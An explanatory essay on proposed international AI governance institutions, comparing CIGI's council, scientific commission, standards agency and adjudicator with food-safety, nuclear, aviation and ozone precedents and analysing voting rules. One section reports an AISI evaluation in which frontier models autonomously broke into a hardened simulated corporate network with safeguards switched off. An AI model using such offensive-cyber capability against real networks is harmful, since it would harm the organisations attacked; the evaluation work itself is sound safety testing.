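# Institutions for international AI governance: a council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and an adjudicator

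## The four proposed bodies and the treaty behind them

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many plans for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) internationally. One of the fullest is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It proposes a council of government representatives to take political decisions, a commission of scientists to assess risks, an agency to write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator to decide disputes. It also proposes a joint laboratory for systems too risky for any company or country to build alone. The recommendations are preliminary, and many details are still missing.

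### Treaties, organisations and frontier models

A treaty is a written agreement by which states, or international organisations, create legal rights and duties for themselves under international law. A written agreement is a treaty if the parties meant it to bind them in this way, and its title matters little. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments use "convention", "agreement" and "protocol" loosely, and the same basic rules apply to them all. For many treaties, a state signs first and gives its final consent later, by ratification.

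Governments that adopt voluntary rules do not consent to be bound by them. They often call a document a "declaration" because they want to record an aspiration without taking on a duty. The 2023 code of conduct for AI developers from the G7, a group of rich democracies, is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no treaty. The Council of Europe, a regional body whose conventions non-members may also join, began negotiating the first binding treaty on AI in 2022 and opened it for signature in September 2024, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). But each country can decide how that treaty applies to its private sector, which includes most of the leading AI developers. A binding treaty also does not by itself provide inspectors or penalties, so designers of AI treaties attach bodies to them.

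The *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* define an international organisation as a body established by a treaty or similar instrument, with its own legal personality. It can therefore hold duties and be held responsible for breaking them. It acts through its organs, which are the persons or bodies given that status by its rules. The *UN Charter* (1945) lists six principal organs, including the General Assembly, the Security Council, the International Court of Justice and the Secretariat, which is the permanent staff. Article 100 forbids the staff to take instructions from any government. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open whether their proposed bodies would be organs of a single organisation or separate from one another. Each could be new or develop from an existing body.

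The models at issue are frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, so a fixed compute threshold will let through increasingly capable models each year.

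### Why act internationally

An AI system can cause harm outside the country where it was built. Criminals can use a foreign model to write malicious code or get help with a pathogen, and an accident with a widely used system can also affect many countries. Ho and colleagues argue that this weakens national regulation even at home, since a country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by systems that other governments did not regulate. Unlike nuclear material, AI tools can also move around the world "leaving very little trace", as Guterres (2023) pointed out in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*.

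A state that relaxes its AI rules keeps most of the commercial and military gain, while the added risk falls on everyone. Every state has this incentive, so all of them may end up with laxer rules than any would choose if it could trust the others to keep theirs strict. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. A treaty helps only if it changes these incentives, which requires each party to be able to check that the others are complying.

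An obvious objection to creating new bodies is that national law or existing international law may be enough. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes both versions. In the first, a few key countries regulate AI at home and rely on the effects abroad. Export controls on AI chips already work this way, as does the "Brussels effect", the spread of European Union rules to other jurisdictions. The second version, common among international lawyers, is that existing law on human rights, armed conflict and state responsibility already covers AI.

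The first version of the objection is strong as long as a few countries host the leading developers and control the supply of chips, but it does not address incentives. The states best placed to regulate frontier AI also have the most to gain from lax rules. If two or three of them agree to be strict on condition that the others are, they have made an international agreement, whatever they call it. The objection does show that such an agreement could start small. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group of states could adopt their proposed safety rules first, although every state would eventually have to join.

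It is uncertain whether governments would sign such a treaty. *International AI Institutions* warns that states now prefer extending existing bodies to founding new ones, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. But Greminger (2026), in a speech for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that states with very different world views have recently agreed on a convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. These agreements are evidence that large treaties are still possible, but weaker evidence that this one is, since neither requires the strongest states to hold back a technology they are racing to build.

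### From "an IPCC" or "an IAEA" to several bodies

The first prominent calls relied on a single model. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) proposed "something like an IAEA", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a set level of capability or compute. Before such an agency existed, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme, and individual countries could follow. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

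*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, October 2023) proposed a panel modeled on the IPCC that would report regularly on AI's capabilities and risks but stay out of regulation. If the panel found that an AI model was dangerous, it would have no power to act on that finding. An inspectorate, by contrast, can examine a developer but needs someone else to decide how much danger is too much.

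In July 2023, Ho and colleagues had already started from the functions of international governance rather than from analogies. They sorted these functions into four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The CIGI design, a year later, included a separate political council and a court, which their scheme did not.

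### How a convention and a protocol work together

The legal method in CIGI's proposal comes largely from environmental law. A framework convention sets out aims, principles and procedures. Protocols then add specific duties, and states join each protocol separately.

The treaties on the ozone layer show how this works. In the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), governments accepted a general duty to take appropriate measures and cooperate on research, and they agreed on a procedure for adopting protocols, but they set no limit on any chemical. They used that procedure to adopt the Montreal Protocol (1987), which limited the production and consumption of named substances, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the United Nations guide, the Protocol stems from Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention, which contain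 the general duty and the procedure. The negotiators in Montreal could therefore argue about chemicals and dates without reopening the question of whether to act.

One weakness of this method is that a state can join the convention, take the credit and stay out of the protocol, or the protocol may never be adopted. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) therefore favour a hybrid for AI, a broad convention that already contains specific obligations on the points where states agree. Cass-Beggs and colleagues keep the two instruments separate but want governments to adopt the convention and at least one protocol as soon as possible, because dangerous systems might arrive within a few years.

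The proposed convention would commit its parties to "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. Its three aims would be to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future. A Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of member states, would steer the work. The proposal also outlines nine possible protocols, on subjects such as access to AI tools, military use and concentrations of power.

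The first proposed protocol, the Protocol on Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI (the safety protocol), covers the use of AI as a weapon or to make weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. The proposal puts it first because the harm could be catastrophic and could come soon, and because states share an interest in avoiding it. Each state would have three duties. It would prohibit, anywhere under its effective control, AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised them. It would also enforce the common standards and cooperate with verification, including the monitoring of relevant AI facilities.

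This protocol would create the council, commission, agency and adjudicator. The paper advises against creating them in the convention because that would slow agreement. A state that joined only the convention would therefore accept its principles without being subject to supervision.

### Four tiers of risk

The safety protocol would sort AI systems, existing or planned, into four tiers, each with its own rule:

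- Tier one, negligible risk: no common restrictions apply. Each government may regulate such systems or leave them alone, though shared rules on liability might still cover them.
- Tier two, manageable risk: everyone who develops or uses such a system needs a licence. National authorities may issue the licences but must follow global standards. These could require safety tests by outsiders and enough cybersecurity to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
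- Tier three, tolerable risk: only the international joint laboratory may develop and run such systems.
- Tier four, unacceptable risk: nobody may develop such systems until better methods of safety and control bring the risk down to a tolerable level.

The tier names can be confusing, because a "tolerable" risk is higher than a "manageable" one. They also refer only to global public safety, so a biased hiring program may do real damage and still be in tier one.

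Cass-Beggs and colleagues call the scheme illustrative and give no numbers for its boundaries. For comparison, they cite nuclear power, where the chance of severe core damage must usually be below one in 10,000 per year. Different bodies handle setting such a figure for AI and judging whether a given system exceeds it, because the first would be a political decision and the second a scientific one.

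The scientific task is the harder of the two to picture in practice. Tiers three and four forbid outsiders even to develop a system, so someone has to estimate its risk before it exists, from proxies such as training compute and from experience with earlier models. Where scientists disagree, regulators would use the most cautious estimate in the reasonable range. The authors expect this to push developers to improve the science of risk evaluation. It could also put many frontier models in the upper tiers just because nobody can yet say how dangerous they are, and governments with large AI industries would surely object.

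How much the scheme restricts depends on how AI and safety research progress. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, almost all systems would fall into the two lower tiers, and national regulators would do most of the work. If capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them, many of the most advanced systems would become off limits to companies and individual governments.

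### What each body would do

In an appendix, Cass-Beggs and colleagues list the possible functions of each body. The table gives those of the four governing bodies.

| Body | Functions in the CIGI design |
|---|---|
| Council | Decides on amendments to the protocol, the risk tiers, priorities for joint AI development, and enforcement actions; considers recommendations from the commission, agency and laboratory; holds deliberative assemblies |
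| Commission | Assesses the risk of types of AI models and systems, from evidence such as capability tests and from proxies such as compute; keeps the assessments up to date; advises the council and the agency |
| Agency | Writes common standards for licensing compute providers, developers and users; drafts liability rules; accredits the national or other bodies that license and audit; does that work itself where a country has no such body; monitors compliance by states, including at the level of firms; sets guidelines for enforcement and recommends measures to member states |
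| Adjudicator | Decides disputes between states, under existing international law and new legal frameworks that the council adopts; hears cases from places without adequate law, for example on liability; reports findings to the council and recommends remedies or penalties |

Compute providers, the first group on the agency's licensing list, are companies that own data centres and rent out computing power. Licensing them gives the agency a second point of control, because an unlicensed developer would still need someone's machines.

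The council holds more power than its short entry suggests. It sets the tiers, chooses the enforcement actions and adopts new law for the adjudicator to apply. The adjudicator only recommends penalties. Three of the four rows involve enforcement, but the authors do not specify the order in which the bodies would act. They concede that enforcement needs further work, and that much of the technology for detecting how people use computing power around the world was not ready in 2024.

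The joint laboratory would run the only computing facility allowed to train systems above the ceiling for licensed development. It could build such a system if the agency recommended it, the council authorised it and the likely benefits to the world justified it. It would also do safety research on behalf of all countries. The CIGI paper proposes a single laboratory because competitors in a race cut corners on safety, and it predicts that even this laboratory would sometimes hold back from training the most powerful models it could. Ho and colleagues had instead imagined a research project without a monopoly, modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. They worried that it would struggle to get access to companies' models and would draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. A laboratory with a monopoly would have its own models to study, but governments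 would have to give up their most valuable AI projects to it, and the most powerful systems in the world would be in one place. The CIGI paper leaves the danger of concentrated power to a separate protocol.

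## Why assessment, decision, supervision and judgment are separated

The CIGI design might need all four governing bodies to place one AI model in a risk tier and enforce that tier's rule. A single organisation could do this with fewer meetings, so dividing the work needs a justification. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give part of it, and the rest is familiar from older kinds of regulation.

### The case for separate bodies

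How dangerous a model is and how much danger to accept are different questions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. Better evidence can show that an estimate of either was wrong, but no experiment can show that a chance of one in 10,000 is low enough. That depends on what people would get in return, who would bear the harm and how much they mind. Two governments could accept the same estimate and still disagree, perhaps because one has too few doctors and would take more risk to get AI-designed medicines sooner. Under the proposed safety protocol, states would accept global risks only where global benefits justify them, and would make these choices through a process that represents the whole world.

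The reason to give these two questions to separate bodies is incentives, since the same officials could otherwise answer both. If the commission's scientists also voted on the tiers, a high estimate could take a company's best model off the market. Governments and companies would therefore lobby the scientists, and outsiders could not tell whether a published estimate came from evidence or from a bargain. Ho and colleagues want a "clear buffer" between experts and policymakers for this reason. They also worry that AI has no established discipline comparable to climate science to protect the work from political interests if governments nominate the experts.

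Governments have a similar problem when they assess their own companies. The United States and China host most frontier development, and each has a reason to find its own models safe and the other's dangerous. Even an honest American assessment of an American model might not convince the Chinese government.

Supervisors are poor judges of complaints about their own findings. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke objected to London's College of Physicians judging a case in which it could fine the doctor and keep half the money. The proposed agency would be in a similar position if it ruled on complaints, because it would also monitor compliance and, in some countries, issue licences. An outside judge also makes a state's promises harder to break. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, adopt a definition of "hard" law with three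 parts: precise rules, binding duties, and a third party with authority to interpret and apply them. States that accept all three face greater consequences if they go back on their word.

The CIGI design only partly follows this reasoning. The agency would both write the standards and monitor compliance with them. The adjudicator's listed functions include disputes between states but not complaints against the agency, although its general role is wide enough to cover them. Because the council makes the final decision on penalties, a state with enough allies there could lose its case and still avoid a penalty. The reasoning also calls only for different people with separate mandates and superiors, who could all work within one organisation.

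### How food safety divides the work

International food regulators have divided the work this way for decades, through two bodies run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO). The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which first met in 1956, assesses additives, contaminants and residues of animal drugs. Its members serve as individual experts and do not represent their governments. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which dates from 1963, consists of governments and adopts food standards.

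A case usually starts when governments in a Codex committee ask JECFA to examine a substance. For many substances, the scientists take the highest dose with no observed effect in animals or people and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For animal drugs, JECFA also recommends residue limits for meat that would keep consumers below this intake. Governments in Codex then adopt the limits, reject them or send the question back.

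The dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, went through all these steps. In 2004 JECFA relied on a study of six volunteers, in which a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect on the heart. It divided this dose by ten to allow for differences between people, and by another five because the study was so small. It then rounded the result, 1.34, down to an acceptable daily intake of one microgram per kilogram. Governments argued for eight years. In July 2012 Codex adopted residue limits by 69 votes to 67, despite opposition from the European Union and China.

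Governments, not JECFA, chose between exporters who wanted to sell the meat and consumers who did not want the drug in it, by a margin of two votes in a secret ballot. As a separate scientific committee, JECFA gave governments a common figure to debate, but not all of them accepted it. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's own assessor, concluded in 2009 that the volunteer study was too weak to support any acceptable intake.

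Other bodies handle supervision and judgment. National authorities inspect food, and World Trade Organization panels hear disputes between governments about import bans, using Codex standards as a benchmark.

Food safety is therefore good evidence that the division can work, but it would be harder to maintain for AI. Toxicologists have decades of data on how harm rises with dose, and nobody has comparable data for AI models. Unlike AI, ractopamine did not become more powerful while governments argued about it, and no country's military position depended on it.

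### A test case from December 2026

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a British ministry, published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results are a useful example here because they are about as clear as an assessment of a frontier model can be.

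*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI models attacked the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network had separate zones for corporate systems, management and research, and its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated defences on each machine. Each model started on an outside computer with access to the network but no password. It had to take over the Windows systems in the research zone by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI gave the models this goal and no further help.

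Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that on AISI's test network GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

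These results would establish for a commission that, without their safeguards, these models can find and carry out a new attack on a fairly well defended network, cheaply and without human help. Luck is not a plausible explanation for 23 successes in 23 completed runs, and the older model's failures show that the test was not trivial. Placing a model like this in tier one (negligible risk) would be hard to defend.

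The commission would need more evidence to choose between the higher tiers. Zorz reports that no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Further tests could fill these gaps, so filling them is a job for scientists. The results also don't describe the public version of either model, because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. They are better evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights, since a thief could try to strip the safeguards out.

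No amount of testing would settle whether such a model belongs in tier two, which would let OpenAI sell it under licence, or tier three, which would reserve it for the joint laboratory. The choice depends partly on how much governments value giving defenders the same skills to find and repair flaws. It also depends on how governments weigh a company's losses against a small chance of disaster for people in other countries, who may never use the model.

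The commission's work would stop at estimating the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, it concluded that selling such a model adds between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-100 chance per year of a cyberattack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is then between $100 million and $10 billion a year, and under the cautious rule in the CIGI design regulators would use the higher figure. The council would have to decide whether the benefits are worth that much, and whether expected loss is the right measure, since many people would pay more to avoid one trillion-dollar disaster than to avoid many small losses with the same total.

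In the real case, one company did most of this alone. OpenAI's own safety framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. As Constantin reports, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November, and AISI later said that its results support the rating. OpenAI thus wrote the threshold, judged its own model against it and decided to release it. AISI checked only the judgment about capability, and it published about two weeks after the launch, although it had tested a pre-release version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with advice to defenders, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That advice helps companies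 protect their networks, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether to sell the model.

### Objections to the division

Every handover takes time, and AI advances quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a test attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, two models had succeeded in every attempt against a much harder network. If a council took eight years to decide on a frontier model, as Codex did on the feed additive ractopamine, the model would be obsolete long before the vote. Ho and colleagues share this concern and suggest that smaller groups of states may have to deal with urgent risks first, and that less formal scientific panels may serve better than a large commission.

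However, most of the delay over ractopamine came from disagreement between governments. A merged body would have had the same disagreement, and its scientists would have been drawn into it. The handover can be quick if the council sets the boundaries between tiers in advance. A new assessment could then move a model to another tier at once, without a vote, and governments could review the result afterwards. But governments would be bound by findings they had not yet seen, and those with large AI industries might refuse.

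Separate bodies may also dispute who is responsible for what. In the CIGI design, the commission would assess types of models while the agency would oversee the auditors who examine developers, and both would want the results of the same capability tests. When a state breaks the rules, the agency would recommend measures to member states and the adjudicator would recommend penalties to the council, so governments could receive conflicting advice about the same breach. These are drafting problems that a treaty could fix by assigning each task to one body. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith point out that AI policy already suffers from poorly defined agency responsibilities. Four new bodies could easily add to the confusion.

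A shortage of skilled people is probably a bigger problem than money. Governments would have to pay for assessment under any design, and assessment is becoming harder. AISI spent five months designing and building its Zero Energy test with help from a private security firm, and the models solved it the first time it was used. Few people can build such tests, and in 2023 Ho and colleagues described AI safety talent as very scarce. If the commission, the agency and the joint laboratory each hired its own testers, all three might have too few. They could instead share test results, or order tests from national institutes such as AISI, as long as each drew its own conclusions.

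A deeper objection is that no assessment is free of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. JECFA's factor of 50 is an example. The data gave 67 micrograms, but no measurement showed that 50 was the right margin for a small study. AISI made comparable choices when it switched off the safeguards and left out human defenders. A commission would also make such choices whenever it decided which estimates of risk were reasonable enough to count, and under the CIGI design's cautious rule, the most alarming of those estimates would guide the regulators.

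The objection is correct, so scientists cannot simply supply the facts and leave the values to politicians. Codex procedures partly address this by calling for a "risk assessment policy", in which governments and the scientists write down in advance how assessors should handle such choices. A council could likewise tell the commission to test models both with and without safeguards, and specify how wide a margin to leave when evidence is limited. The scientists would still make some value judgments, but the important ones would be written down, and a government could challenge them before it knew which company they would hurt.

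### Other designs compared

Other proposals divide the same work differently, and some hardly divide it at all.

Ho and colleagues begin with eight functions, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips, and group those they expect to reinforce one another. They therefore keep scientific assessment separate but put standard setting and any monitoring in one body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. The case for combining them is that international bodies that deal with aviation and money laundering already set standards and check whether governments follow them. Ho and colleagues say the functions could be split in several ways and leave open whether another arrangement would work better.

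Erdélyi and Goldsmith favour one lead organisation, either new or adapted from an existing body. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested calling it the International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It would bring together people from governments, industry and universities for discussion and help to create uniform standards. Their reasons count against separation. They describe regulation as a chain of tasks, from noticing a problem through writing rules to supervision, enforcement and revision, and argue that the rules fail if the tasks do not fit together. They also think that regulators lack the expertise to work alone. Both points are fair, but a body in which companies help to write the standards needs the buffer between experts and interests more than most.

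*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic plan: halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. The plan keeps the council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent.

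| Design | Advises | Decides | Monitors | Judges disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Commission | Council | Agency | Adjudicator, which recommends penalties to the council |
| Ho and colleagues | Commission on Frontier AI | Advanced AI Governance Organization, on standards | The same organisation, perhaps with industry groups | None of the four proposed institutions |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | Experts inside the single organisation | The same organisation, on standards | Not part of its main role | Not part of its main role |
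| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body | Executive Council | Coalition Technical Body, alongside the two powers' own verification | Each party checks compliance to its own satisfaction |

The plan from Scher and colleagues departs furthest from the CIGI design, because it hardly relies on assessments of individual models. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low. By the plan's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they doubt that regulators or a standards body could judge whether an advanced system is safe. If they are right, even an independent commission could not tell the council whether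 such a system is safe.

A fixed limit is also quick to apply, since an inspector can compare a training run with a number without waiting for a scientific report. Under this plan, the Zero Energy results would matter only as a reason to move the limit. But a fixed limit allows more capable models each year, as Scher and colleagues accept, so the Executive Council would still need someone to tell it what those models can do. Its first members would be two rival governments, each with reason to doubt the other's assessment.

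## The council: seats, votes and vetoes

Scher and colleagues would start their Executive Council with two governments. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the council the widest powers in the CIGI design, but do not say how many states would sit on it or how they would vote. Depending on the membership and voting rules, the same powers could go to two governments, a majority of small states or any single state with a veto.

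### What only the council would decide

The council alone would set the risk tiers, amend the safety protocol, choose priorities for joint AI development, and decide on enforcement. Choosing priorities is as political as setting risk limits. For example, a vaccine project and a clean-energy project might compete for the same computers in the joint laboratory, and no test result shows which should go first.

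Every state that joined the convention would belong to its Conference of the Parties, where states would negotiate further protocols. The council would run one protocol between those negotiations, so a separate council makes sense only if it is smaller than the Conference or can meet at short notice. The IAEA has both kinds of body. Its General Conference of all members meets once a year, approves the budget and may discuss anything the agency's Statute covers. Its Board of Governors has 35 of the agency's roughly 180 members, carries out the agency's functions and meets whenever it chooses.

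A discussion forum can include the same governments as a council, but its conclusions are not binding. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the need to develop AI safely, which did not require any of them to change their laws. A council decision would bind even governments that voted against it, so governments would fight much harder over seats and votes.

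### Four ways of allotting seats and votes

The IAEA Board reserves some seats for leading nuclear states. Each year, the outgoing Board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from each of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, mostly by fixed regional quotas, such as five for Latin America and four for Africa. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority decides most questions, but the budget needs two-thirds.

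This method requires governments to agree on what "advanced" means. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, describes two attempts. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of sharing out the seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor would work. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. An AI council would face the same problem. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips but develops few frontier models, so its rank would depend on whether chipmaking equipment or models counted for more.

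The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, elects every member of its Council. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, names three categories of members: states of chief importance in air transport, other states that contribute most to facilities for international flights, and further states chosen so that every major region is represented. ICAO's election rules provide for a separate vote in each category. ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028* lists 10 states in the first category, 12 in the second and 14 in the third, for a total of 36.

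Russia, a major aviation power, lost its seat on the ICAO Council in the 2022 election, after its invasion of Ukraine, and is not among the states elected in 2025. Elections to an AI council could also remove a state that flouted the rules, but a leading AI state that lost its seat would have less reason to comply.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives its members unequal votes. Under its Articles of Agreement, each member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota. The quota is the member's financial stake in the Fund, measured in the Fund's own unit of account, and depends largely on the size of the member's economy. Basic votes make up only about 5.5 percent of the total. Some major decisions, such as changing the quotas, need 85 percent of all votes. The United States holds about 16 percent,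 so it can block these decisions alone, although the Articles contain no explicit American veto. An AI treaty could weight votes by computing power in the same way.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has all parties, rather than a council, set its limits. After an expert assessment, any proposal to tighten the limits on a listed chemical must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting. They must first try to agree by consensus. If that fails, the change needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can impose a change on the other. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

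The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the controls on a chemical it already covers through an adjustment, which needs no new ratification. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought forward the end of CFC production in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996, with a few exceptions. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes the Copenhagen adjustments as binding on all parties. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that accept it. An equivalent AI council could move the boundary between two existing tiers by vote, but rules on anything new would bind only the states that accepted them.

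Under the ozone treaty's original voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to include parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrial countries used most of these chemicals, so a few of them could have blocked any change. *The London Amendment* (1990), published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developing and industrial countries. It also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out in 1987, joined in 1991 and 1992. Money was probably the main reason, but the new rule also meant that heavy users could no longer control the vote.

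### An example with 36 seats

A hypothetical AI council shows how much the voting rule matters. It has 36 seats, as many as ICAO's council. Two belong to the leading AI states, ten to other states with major chip industries or computing capacity, and 24 to the rest of the world. For group voting, the first 12 states form a technology group. All 36 states vote on a stricter threshold that would move the most capable commercial models from tier two to tier three, where only the joint laboratory could run them.

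| Voting rule | What the threshold needs | Who can block it | If only the two leading states vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 24 votes | Any 13 states | It passes, 34 to 2 |
| Two-thirds plus a majority in each group | 24 votes, including 7 of the 12 technology states and 13 of the 24 others | 6 technology states, 12 of the others, or any 13 states | It passes, 34 to 2 |
| Two-thirds plus a veto for each leading state | 24 votes, including both leading states | Either leading state, or any 13 states | It fails |

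Under plain two-thirds voting, the 24 states without major AI industries could pass a decision with no support from the 12 technology states. Even voting together, the states that had to shut down or hand over their models could not block a decision unless they won over at least one other state. This would be hard to defend, and the technology states would probably not join on such terms.

Requiring a majority in each group removes that possibility. The 24 other states would need at least seven technology states, and with only seven they would need 17 of their own votes to reach 24 votes. The technology states could not impose a threshold either, since even if all 12 agreed they would need 13 of the others. But the two leading states could still lose, because they would need four of the ten other technology states to block a threshold. One of them could also outvote its rival with the support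 of six more technology states and 17 of the others.

With a veto, either leading state could block a threshold that the other 35 states supported. Passing a threshold it wanted would be harder, because even the two leading states together would need 22 of the remaining 34 votes.

Weighted voting could produce something in between. Suppose one leading state had 45 percent of the world's AI computing power, the other had 25 percent, the next ten had 25 percent between them and the remaining 24 had 5 percent. Under a rule like the original ozone test, a threshold would need 24 votes to pass, from states with at least half of the computing power. If one leading state voted no, the others would still have at least 55 percent. If both did, the rest would have only 30 percent, so the two would have a joint veto. If votes were instead weighted by computing power and a threshold needed 85 percent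 of them, either leading state could block it alone, and so could the next ten acting together.

A joint veto would protect the leading states from everyone else but not from each other. The United States and China probably need protection from each other more, since each has more to fear from a threshold written by its rival than from one written by small countries.

### Would leading states join without a veto?

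The states best able to build dangerous AI systems could also do the most damage to the treaty by staying out. They may refuse to join without a veto, but a veto would let each of them block any limit that hurt its own companies and any penalty for breaking existing limits.

Powerful states accept councils without a veto at the IAEA and ICAO, but neither organisation is good evidence that a leading state would let a majority restrict its most valuable technology. The United States, Russia and China all sit on the IAEA Board and can be outvoted there. However, the Board's most intrusive work falls mainly on other countries, because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. ICAO members that lose a vote on an aviation standard can give notice that their own rules will differ.

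The ozone treaty is better evidence, since its adjustments do bind the largest producers without an opt-out. Governments could accept these votes more easily because the votes were limited to chemicals known in advance, an expert assessment came first, and either group could stop the other from imposing a change. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, under the threat of a vote. The treaty also made it costly to stay out, because parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from outsiders and later exports to them.

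AI is a much harder case because companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and no army depended on them for an advantage over its rivals. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, which would put real pressure on most countries but less on a state that made its own chips or controlled much of the supply. The ozone treaty also lets a state withdraw with a year's notice, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar clause. A leading state outvoted on something it considered vital to its security could then leave.

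The case against a veto is sometimes overstated, because a veto blocks new decisions without cancelling old ones. If the safety protocol set strict tier boundaries from the start, neither leading state could loosen them without the other's consent. Each would also have a reason to respect them, since violating them would give its rival an excuse to do the same. A veto is much more dangerous in enforcement, where every penalty is a new decision that the offending state could block, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can already do with sanctions on themselves.

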